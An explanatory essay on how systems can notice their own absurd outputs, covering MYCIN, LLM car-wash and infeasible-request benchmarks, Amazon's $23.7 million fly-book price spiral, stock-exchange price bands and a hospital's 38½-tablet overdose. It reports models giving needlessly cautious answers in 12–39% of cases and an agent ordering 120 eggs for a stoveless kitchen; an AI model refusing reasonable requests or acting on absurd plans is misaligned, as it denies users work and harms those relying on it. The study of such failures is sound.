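# Training AI systems to recognize when their own outputs are absurd in context

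## What counts as an absurd output, and the ways a system can notice one

An automated system can follow its instructions exactly and still produce something that any bystander would call absurd. Pricing software once listed a book about fly genetics at $23.7 million. A language model running a café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, would recommend only a two-week course of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera, who would most likely die long before the course ended. Engineers have long added external checks to such systems. More recently, researchers have also tried to train systems to recognize absurd outputs themselves before they act.

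An output is absurd in context when it is plainly unreasonable in the situation, even if it is well formed and correct by the system's own rules. MYCIN's rules were about killing bacteria, and the antibiotic it recommended would presumably have killed them.

Absurd outputs differ from outputs that are merely wrong. Suppose a model writes that a minor composer was born in 1847, when the right year is 1849. A reader would need a reference book to catch the mistake. If the model adds that the composer's first symphony premiered in 1840, a reader can tell something is wrong without one, because the premiere comes before the birth.

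Absurd outputs also differ from merely unusual ones, which can be correct, since a rare book can be worth a fortune. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) describes a related statistical idea, the contextual anomaly, which is a value that is normal in one setting and out of place in another. Its example is a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week. Spending the same $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly. Anomaly detection flags values or actions that are far from what past data or a reference value would predict, and it catches many absurd outputs. But it can also flag reasonable behaviour, since the July shopper may be catering a wedding. It can miss absurd outputs too, because a two-week course of tetracycline, the drug MYCIN picked, is not statistically unusual.

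A system can be said to notice an absurd output if the absurdity causes it to stop, revise the output or hand the decision to a person. This definition leaves open whether the system has anything like a person's sense of absurdity.

### Why a system misses what a bystander sees

MYCIN's inputs did not include the relevant fact. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the cholera case as an example of a program that does not recognize its own limitations. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) lists the things MYCIN could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Because MYCIN could not represent death, it could not take into account that the patient would die first, and applying its rules more carefully would not have helped. Anomaly detectors have the same limit, because their designers must decide in advance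 what counts as context. A detector with no record of the month, for example, cannot distinguish July from Christmas. McCarthy's draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) concluded that, until programs have some common sense, a human has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

Language models are trained on text about nearly everything, so their absurd outputs more often come from failing to use a relevant fact than from lacking it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

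Models can give absurd answers even when they know the fact that should rule them out. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that are impossible for some everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Another, GLM-5.1, recognised the problem but went along with the request in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues then took failures of this kind from four models and asked only about the relevant fact, without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases.

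That is good evidence of unused knowledge, with two limits. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had already tripped up a model, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They also asked again only where the model had already mentioned the problem, so we don't know how many of the failures where it didn't mention the problem come from ignorance.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at how such a fact affects a decision. On seven models with downloadable weights, they measured the preference for walking over driving at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. If the need for the car settled the question, the car-wash curve would be flat. Instead, in all seven models it had the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was shifted towards driving, and six of the models switched from walking to driving only somewhere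 between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car counted as one consideration among others, and a short enough distance outweighed it.

A system may also have the fact but an objective, the quantity it is built to maximise, that does not depend on it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective covers only some of the variables under a system's control, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport fast would give no weight to the speed limit or the passengers' survival. A language model's objective comes from its training.

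### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to answer requests.

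In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer can be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is correct.

This recipe has no direct penalty for absurdity, so whether an absurd output is penalised depends on what the examples contain and what the scorer checks. For example, a scorer that checks only the arithmetic of a travel plan will reward a plan that leaves the car at home, even when the trip requires the car.

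Absurd outputs can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through tools, such as placing orders or querying a database. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. A person can read a chat assistant's absurd answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already made a purchase by the time anyone reads its output.

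### Where a check can sit

A plausibility check tests whether an output could be right in its situation before anyone or anything acts on it. The simplest kind is a fixed rule outside the system. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes such a rule in a tool for exploring arguments about a scenario in plain English. Before a user sees the language model's answer, the server compares every citation with the document collection and every quotation with the passages it supplied. A draft that fails goes back to the model once, and if the second draft also fails, the user gets a short notice instead. Anyone can read a rule like this and predict what it will do, but it catches only the errors its author foresaw. For example, an accurate quotation passes even if it has nothing to do with the question.

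A learned detector replaces the hand-written rule with a model of normal behaviour built from past data, as in credit-card fraud detection. Chandola and colleagues list the difficulties, including that the boundary of "normal" is unclear and that normal behaviour keeps changing.

A second language model can read the output along with a description of the situation and judge it using general knowledge that no detector has. But it can make errors of its own. When Li and colleagues gave a judging model the hidden constraint in a question, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong on versions of the question where the constraint did not apply.

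Developers can instead ask the same model whether its answer makes sense, or run a self-consistency check, which means sampling several answers and treating disagreement as a warning. The re-asking experiment by Wu and colleagues is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which fact to ask about. A softer hint about feasibility raised the success rate above 90% for only two of the four models.

The last place to look for signs of an absurd output is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes text. They may contain traces of a problem that don't appear in its output. Researchers can measure activations and alter them to see what changes.

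*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways to connect a check to a system, covering predictive models in general. A fully separate filter is easy to add to an existing system, and it is clear why it stopped a given case. Because it uses only the input, it can reject cases unlike the training data but cannot detect familiar-looking cases that the system gets wrong. A check that uses the system's output can detect those, provided the system's confidence is informative. Building the check into the model lets training improve both together, but this requires knowing the model well and may require a new training method.

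"Trained to notice" means that the ability to notice absurd outputs is built into the model through training. An outside check leaves the system as likely to produce absurd outputs as before, so it has to catch every one. Training can change which outputs the system produces, and it can draw on anything the model has learned, including facts that no rule-writer thought of. But training may instead make the model more cautious in general, which looks the same as noticing absurdity on many tests.

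### False alarms, misses and the option to decline

A false alarm is a reasonable output that the check flags. A miss is an absurd output that it lets through. Imagine a grocer's ordering program, and a check that flags any order above some multiple of the usual quantity:

| Order, and what the grocer knows | Times the usual quantity | Absurd? | Flag above 2.5 | Flag above 5 | Flag above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
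| Milk | 1 | no | correct | correct | correct |
| Ice cream; the freezer is broken | 1 | yes | miss | miss | miss |
| Apples | 1.2 | no | correct | correct | correct |
| Bread | 1.5 | no | correct | correct | correct |
| Cheese, for a customer's party | 2 | no | correct | correct | correct |
| Fresh fish; the shop shuts tomorrow for two weeks | 3 | yes | correct | miss | miss |
| Candles; a storm is coming | 4 | no | false alarm | correct | correct |
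| Lettuce; trade is as usual | 6 | yes | correct | correct | miss |
| Turkeys, the week before Christmas | 10 | no | false alarm | false alarm | correct |
| Bananas; someone typed two extra zeros | 100 | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| **Misses / false alarms** | | | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 |

Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 20 removes both false alarms but adds two misses. No sensible threshold catches the ice cream order, because the score doesn't account for the broken freezer. Catching it would take a threshold below 1, which would stop all ten orders.

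Language models can also miss a real problem or see one that isn't there, and tests often count only one of these errors. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, for example by replacing a couch too heavy to carry with a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the constraint applied, but took the needlessly cautious option in 18% of its answers when the constraint was gone. Across ten models, this rate ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with about 10% for human raters. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a broader set of trap questions did not make it better at telling the paired versions apart. That is a reason to be careful with the large gains Wu and colleagues report from telling a model to check feasibility first. All of their requests are impossible, so their test cannot show whether the instruction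 also makes a model object to reasonable requests.

A system can hold a flagged order for the grocer instead of cancelling it. Declining to answer or act, or passing the decision to someone else, is called abstention, and its theory predates most of machine learning. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition with introducing rejection into classification. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections.

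Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, meaning that the system declines to answer. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer only when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, with which the system answers only when p is above 80%. Researchers have since applied the idea to scoring language models that may decline to answer.

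Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They call classification with a reject option "selective classification". Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers or acts, and risk is the average loss on those cases. If every flagged order in the table waits for the grocer, the three thresholds give coverage of 50%, 70% and 90%, and the absurd orders among those that go through are 1 in 5, 2 in 7 and 3 in 9.

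A system that declines every case makes no errors, so El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what share of cases a system can answer if it must never be wrong. They considered a finite set of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and a system that answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. This system never errs, and the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases it declines shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee no longer holds. Even for classifiers that separate two groups with a straight line, there are some distributions of cases where a system can avoid all error only by declining every case.

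Chow's rule needs reliable probabilities. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. A system that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer, because its stated confidence implies an average loss of 0.1, when the actual average is 0.4.

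## A fly-genetics book priced at $23.7 million

In early April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental genetics. The book was out of print, but Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recalls first taking the price for a joke. But both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had thousands of customer ratings from the past year, and the next day both had raised their prices to nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93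 on April 18. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much.

Eisen assumed somebody had finally noticed, but if so, they don't seem to have fixed the cause. In *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, Anderson (2011) found the price back up to $237.19 on April 23, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported $976.98 two days later. The old schedule of one round a day would have given about $349 and then $562, so the timing or the rules had probably changed.

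Eisen could only guess why the sellers used these rules, and neither seller replied to CNN. Profnath's rule is easy to explain, because a seller who has the book wants to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because it always sets a price above that of another new copy on the same page. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with a long record of good reviews. Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. Under either explanation, both rules make reasonable business sense.

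### The mathematics of the spiral

If bordeebook's price is B, profnath's next price is 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B, or about 1.2684 × B. Each full round therefore raises both prices by about 27%, and after n rounds bordeebook's price is B × 1.2684ⁿ.

Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds of repricing multiply that by 10.78, which comes within $50 of the peak, so the two pricing rules account for essentially the whole rise. Getting from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. If the sellers started from a similar price, the spiral had been running for about six weeks when Eisen's laboratory found it.

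If one seller sets its price at a times the other's, and the other sets its price at b times the first's, each round multiplies prices by ab. Prices grow without limit when ab is above 1, shrink towards zero when it is below 1, and stay constant when it is 1. Because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% was enough to make prices grow without limit. Profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to cancel out bordeebook's actual mark-up. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, prices would have fallen, but slowly, taking about 204 rounds to halve.

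Neither seller could have found the problem by inspecting their own rule, because it depended on the product of the two rules' multipliers and on both rules ignoring everything except the other seller's price. Used copies were listed on the same page at $35.54, with no visible effect on the price of either new copy. Any program could have read that number, unlike the fact that MYCIN lacked.

### What simple checks would have done

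Eisen remarked that the sellers' algorithms had no built-in sanity check. Victor Rosenman, chief executive of the pricing-software company Feedvisor, told CNN that it was "a very basic mistake" and that price ceilings and floors would easily have prevented it. That is true of some ceilings. The table below shows the results of several checks on the spiral, starting from $134.97, and on an invented example, a signed first edition that a dealer listed at $40, the price of an ordinary used copy, before spotting the signature and correcting the price to a fair $5,000.

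| Check | When it first flags the spiral | The signed first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Any single change above 30% | never | false alarm |
| Price more than doubles within a week | round 3, at $275 | false alarm |
| Price above ten times the cheapest used copy | round 5, at $443 | false alarm |
| Fixed ceiling of $1,000 | round 9, at $1,147 | false alarm |
| Fixed ceiling of $100,000 | round 28, at about $105,000 | passes |

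The 30% limit never triggers because each increase is about 27%. A 25% limit would have triggered at the first increase, and would have ended the spiral if the software then stopped for the seller to review the price. If the software only trimmed each increase to 25%, the price would still reach $23.7 million, in about 54 rounds instead of 51. Comparing the price with last week's instead of yesterday's works better because small increases compound.

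The check against used copies works because their prices were not part of the loop. The other new copy would have been a useless reference. At the peak, profnath's price was about $18.65 million, and bordeebook's was only 27% higher, as on every other day. Checking the price against the seller's own rule also finds nothing wrong, because $18.65 million multiplied by 1.270589 gives the listed price. Such a check can catch a typing error or a software fault, but here the software had done the calculation correctly.

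Setting a fixed price ceiling requires knowing roughly what the book is worth. Rosenman said that sellers with more than 100 items cannot watch each price by hand, which is why they buy this software. Such a seller may well set one ceiling for the entire stock, which must be high enough for the most expensive item. A rare-book dealer's $100,000 ceiling would have let the spiral run for four weeks.

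Four of the five checks flag the signed first edition. This does little harm if the flag only prompts a question to the dealer, who can confirm the price in a minute, but it does more harm if the software removes the listing. If the dealer has the only copy for sale anywhere, the used-copy check gives no result because there is no other copy to compare it with.

### The penny listings of December 2014

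Nobody is known to have bought the fly book for millions of dollars. Absurdly low prices are more dangerous, because people buy at once. Between 7pm and 8pm on December 12, 2014, independent sellers' goods were listed on Amazon's UK site for as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), one video-games retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* quotes a merchant who reported losing £100,000 of stock within two hours. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders, but it could not recall those that had shipped.

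Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes the fault as a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny. That would be the fly book's price spiral in reverse, with the sellers' multipliers having a product below 1. Small undercuts are an unlikely cause, however, because the episode lasted about an hour, and two sellers each undercutting by 0.17% would need more than 2,200 rounds to take a £20 game down to a penny. A loop could have done it only with much larger cuts or very rapid repricing. Channel 4 News reported that RepricerExpress was still looking for the cause that weekend, so an ordinary software fault is also possible.

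A price floor, such as what the seller paid for the item, would catch the penny listings whatever the cause. But the floor has to keep working when the repricing tool fails, which it may not do if the tool both stores and enforces it. The check also has to run before the price goes live. Nobody lost money during the ten days Eisen watched the book's price climb, but one of the sellers in Fortune's report lost $15,000 of stock in 40 minutes.

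Bad input can produce the same result even when the repricing tool works as designed. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's seller forum, a seller explains that Amazon's data feed had started to include extra shipping charges. The seller's repricing tool subtracted these charges from the price, so £6 items sold for 67p.

### How stock exchanges set a moving limit

Stock exchanges face a harder version of the problem because bad news can legitimately halve a share price. On May 6, 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators first tested trading halts for individual stocks. On April 5, 2011, the exchanges filed a plan to replace those halts, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission order.

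The LULD ("limit up-limit down") Plan blocks trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, called the reference price. According to *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading*, the exchanges start the day with the opening auction price as the reference, then use the mean price of trades over the past five minutes, recalculated as often as every 30 seconds.

The width of the band depends on the stock's price and tier. The *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, an exchange operator, gives 5% on either side for stocks above $3 in Tier 1, which broadly covers the largest companies, and 10% for those in Tier 2. The band is 20% for stocks between $0.75 and $3, and 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less, for stocks below $0.75. The wider percentages make sense for cheap stocks because a change of a few cents is a large fraction of the price.

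Suppose a Tier 1 stock has averaged $40 over the past five minutes. Its band runs from $38 to $42, so someone who mistakenly offers shares at 40 cents can't sell at that price. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, the stock enters what the plan calls a limit state, and if it stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. According to the Federal Register (2013), the pauses accommodate "more fundamental price moves" rather than erroneous trades or brief shortages of buyers or sellers. Other traders will often correct a mistake within 15 seconds, but a drop caused by real bad news will last longer, and the pause gives people time to work out what the stock is now worth. In the terms of the previous section, the exchange abstains for a few minutes instead of deciding which prices are absurd.

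Because the reference price moves with the market, the band limits how fast a price moves more than how far it goes. A stock that climbs steadily by 1% a minute stays only about 2.5% above its five-minute average, so it could double in 70 minutes without touching a 5% band.

The reference also comes from completed trades, and this would have made the biggest difference to the fly book. Both sellers' rules used asking prices, which can keep rising without a single buyer. An average of actual sales would have stayed the same. But a rare book may not have sold for years, so there may be no recent sales to average.

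### What Amazon checks now

Amazon now runs its own checks on independent sellers' prices. A seller can set a minimum and maximum price for each item, and Amazon deactivates the listing if the price falls outside that range. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from the repricing company Repricer.com, calls this a safety net. Because the check is separate from the repricing tool, it could have stopped the 2014 penny listings for any seller who had set a sensible minimum.

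Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), found that Amazon also sets changing price caps itself, using algorithms and statistical models based on current and past offers on its own site and at other retailers. Amazon removes offers that it classes as pricing errors. If it classes a price as merely too high or uncompetitive, it keeps the offer out of the "Buy Box", the prominent spot where most purchases happen, and shows it less in search results.

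This would probably catch a $23.7 million textbook, although Amazon doesn't publish the formula, and a cap based on recent offers could rise if those offers included the spiral's own prices. Speed matters more than it did in 2011. Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* mentions a German seller with 44,000 products who makes almost a million price changes a day. That is about 23 a day per product, and at that pace the fly book's price would rise from $134.97 to its peak in a little over two days.

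The false alarms fall on rare books, as the table suggests. In an undated forum thread, *Put pricing error software in the bin where it belongs*, a bookseller says that Amazon removed a £75 book as a pricing error while two other copies were listed at £180.99 and £229.99. The book then sold on eBay for £75. Another seller in the thread had listed vintage children's books at £1.99 and £2.99, and Amazon told the seller to charge 15p, the price printed on the covers decades ago. The check can also miss implausibly high prices. A bookseller in *Fair pricing policy* complains that copies at £10 to £20 were withdrawn while another seller's many listings at €2,000 stayed up.

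Reference prices also go out of date. In *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, a seller says that Amazon removed its cheap listings for some products that had been out of stock for years, but kept the old prices as caps. The seller pays the manufacturer £4 for an item that Amazon now caps at £2.80. Threads like these collect complaints, so they show how the check goes wrong but not how often.

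Some sellers have responded by disabling the check. SellerEngine, which makes a repricing tool, tells users who don't know what limits to enter that a one-cent minimum and a very high maximum can effectively keep Amazon from delisting their items. Those limits would also allow a book to be listed for a penny or for $23 million.

Regulators object to Amazon's caps because Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it limits. In February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt banned the system in Germany and ordered Amazon to give up €59 million. According to Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*, the ban covers all three categories, including pricing errors, and allows price controls only in exceptional cases such as price gouging. In those cases Amazon must tell the seller which price triggered the control and what the threshold was. The Wolters Kluwer article criticises the decision,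 partly because some sellers do miscalculate their prices and Amazon's policy covers those errors.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the dispute on January 26, 2027, according to Schebitz (2026) in *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*. In Japan, Amazon has loosened its pricing rule for sellers after a review by the competition authority, Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer*.

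## A hospital order for 38½ pills

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy went to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Benioff Children's Hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, each night. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. Unlike the fly-book sellers, who seem to have had no check on their prices, the hospital had several checks on its drug orders, and its software correctly warned about this one.

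### How one tablet became 38½

*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) explains how the error began with a confusion of units. A resident physician had first entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked her to change the entry to make the total dose 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning total milligrams, but the hospital had set up the software to keep whichever unit the user had last chosen, so it recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed.

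The software then multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight in kilograms. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) gives the pill size as 160 mg, so 38½ pills contain 6,160 mg. At 160 mg per kilogram, that implies a weight of about 38.5 kg. The number of pills matches his weight because each pill happened to contain the same amount the physician typed. The dose she intended works out to about 4.2 mg per kilogram.

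The software displayed alerts, and the physician dismissed them. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The pharmacy did not stop the order either. The later investigation found that the satellite pharmacy was too busy and prone to distraction, according to a summary in *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) by Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon who blogs under that name.

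Next, the order went to a robot that the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot takes pills from the shelves, seals them in bar-coded packages and binds the packages together with plastic rings. A hospital pharmacist, quoted on technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, explained that technicians only sorted the robot's packages by destination. The hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the packages because the robot was so accurate. The robot packed exactly what the order specified.

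The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), which rounds the count to 39, reports that the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, then scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scan confirmed the number. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy also had a reason not to object, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

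He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the pills, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

The barcode scan could not have caught the mistake because it compared the pills with the order, and the order itself was wrong. Accurate dispensing by the robot and correct arithmetic by the fly-book software could not reveal a wrong input either. Once the order had left the pharmacy, the only remaining check on whether the dose made sense for the patient was Levitt's own doubt. The sealed package and matching barcode gave her what looked like two separate reasons to dismiss that doubt, but both came from the same typed number.

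Skeptical Scalpel thinks a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets by hand would probably have questioned the order. That seems right, although paper prescriptions also had problems, such as illegible handwriting and copying mistakes. Wachter counted as many as 50 steps between a paper order and the patient, and he still considers computerised hospitals safer on the whole.

### Why a correct warning failed

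UCSF's staff worked among a great many alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in the medical centre's five adult intensive care units in March 2013, and counted 2,558,760. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones alone came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false, the kind a patient can set off by brushing their teeth.

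A true alarm can also be useless. The reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, but 93% of them were for episodes too short to need treatment, which leaves about 12 that called for action.

These figures are for adult heart monitors rather than children's drug orders, but drug-order software has a similar problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, or roughly one for every ten. Reviewers read the medical records behind 382 of the alerts and found that 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share across all alerts was probably higher.

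Published override rates for such systems run from 46.2% to 96.2%. If 93 alerts in 100 are irrelevant, a careful physician should override 93 of them, so a high rate is not by itself evidence of negligence. The advice to ignore the alerts would have been right on most days. But people stop reading alerts that are nearly always irrelevant, a problem known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as a habit that becomes automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the rare alert that could prevent harm. Drew and colleagues cite a death at another hospital, where monitors sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit could remember hearing them.

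### The arithmetic of rare errors

Bad design causes some needless alerts, but even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 drug orders are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In every 100,000 orders, it flags 9 dangerous ones and about 1,000 safe ones, so less than 1% of its flags are correct.

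If a share b of orders is dangerous, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the safe ones, then the share of flagged orders that are dangerous is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with b. Here the false-alarm rate f is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% of orders that are dangerous.

| Dangerous orders caught | Safe orders flagged | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
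|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Cutting false alarms greatly changes what a physician sees, even if the detector misses more dangerous orders, while catching every dangerous order hardly changes it. Suppose physicians have stopped reading alerts and dismiss 90% of them regardless of content. Of ten dangerous orders, the detector in the top row then flags nine but prevents only about one. If physicians read all 15 alerts from the detector in the bottom row, it prevents five. Real physicians don't dismiss alerts quite so blindly, but the comparison shows why a detector's catch rate is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events, including monitoring a language-model agent.

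Software could block an order instead of showing a warning that someone has to read. But the 1% detector would block 1,000 safe orders for every nine dangerous ones, so blocking makes sense only for extreme cases. A fixed limit of ten times the usual dose would have stopped the order for 38½ tablets. It would also delay treatment for any patient who needs such a dose, perhaps in the kind of research programme that Levitt imagined.

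AHRQ recommends removing trivial alerts, making serious ones look different and interrupting the physician only for those. It also suggests using more of what the hospital knows about the patient. For example, an alert about a drug that can damage the kidneys could appear only for patients whose test results indicate high risk. A programme of this kind at the US Veterans Affairs health system reduced alerts by a small but meaningful amount. One obstacle is that software developers have been reluctant to delete alerts because they could be held liable if a patient came to harm without one, whereas a needless alert has little consequence for them.

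### Detectors that learn what is normal

A single dose limit for all patients has the same weakness as a single price ceiling for a bookseller's entire stock. Doctors prescribe methotrexate in small weekly doses for arthritis and in far larger doses for some cancers, so a limit high enough for the cancer ward would allow a fatal dose for someone with arthritis.

*Better medicine through machine learning* describes a learned detector that takes the patient into account. The software uses past records to model how probable each event is in a given context, such as a particular dose of a drug for a patient with certain characteristics. It flags a new order if the probability is very small. It would allow a large dose of methotrexate for a cancer patient but flag it for an arthritis patient, without anyone having written a rule for either case. The software can also flag a normal dose of a drug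 that doesn't fit any of the patient's diagnoses, which a dose limit can't do.

A detector that learns from past records can miss a mistake that a hospital has made for years, and it can flag correct treatment for a patient with a rare disease. The boy at UCSF took about a dozen medicines for a condition that few hospitals ever see, so a learned detector might well have flagged several of his correct orders. It would almost certainly have flagged the 38½ tablets too, but the existing software had already done that. A learned detector could have helped mainly by raising fewer needless alerts beforehand, so that the physician still had a reason to read this one.

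### How well the newer checkers work

The results on real prescriptions are encouraging. *Better medicine through machine learning* summarises a study in which Gordon Schiff and colleagues compared alerts from MedAware, a commercial learned detector, with patients' charts. Three-quarters of the alerts were valid according to the charts, and 75% of the valid ones were clinically useful, or about 56% of all alerts. On one hospital's internal medicine ward, MedAware raised an alert on only 0.4% of prescriptions, and physicians changed the prescription in response to 43% of the alerts.

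The largest of these tests evaluated MedGuard, another learned checker, which looks for drugs that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that MedGuard flagged about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%) and that physicians accepted 56.55% of the flags.

That is much better than the override rates of older systems, but an accepted flag doesn't always prevent an injury. Some physicians responded by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription, which also helps explain the high acceptance rate. The accepted flags amount to about 1,300 per 100,000 prescriptions, compared with 10 dangerous orders per 100,000 in the example above. A checker that looks for common problems can be right more than half the time, even with a false-alarm rate that would produce far more false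 alarms than correct flags in a search for rare ones.

Acceptance rates also don't measure misses, because they cover only the orders that the software flagged. To count misses, someone has to review the unflagged orders. If 10 in 100,000 orders are dangerous, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to find one, and more if the software had already flagged some of the dangerous ones.

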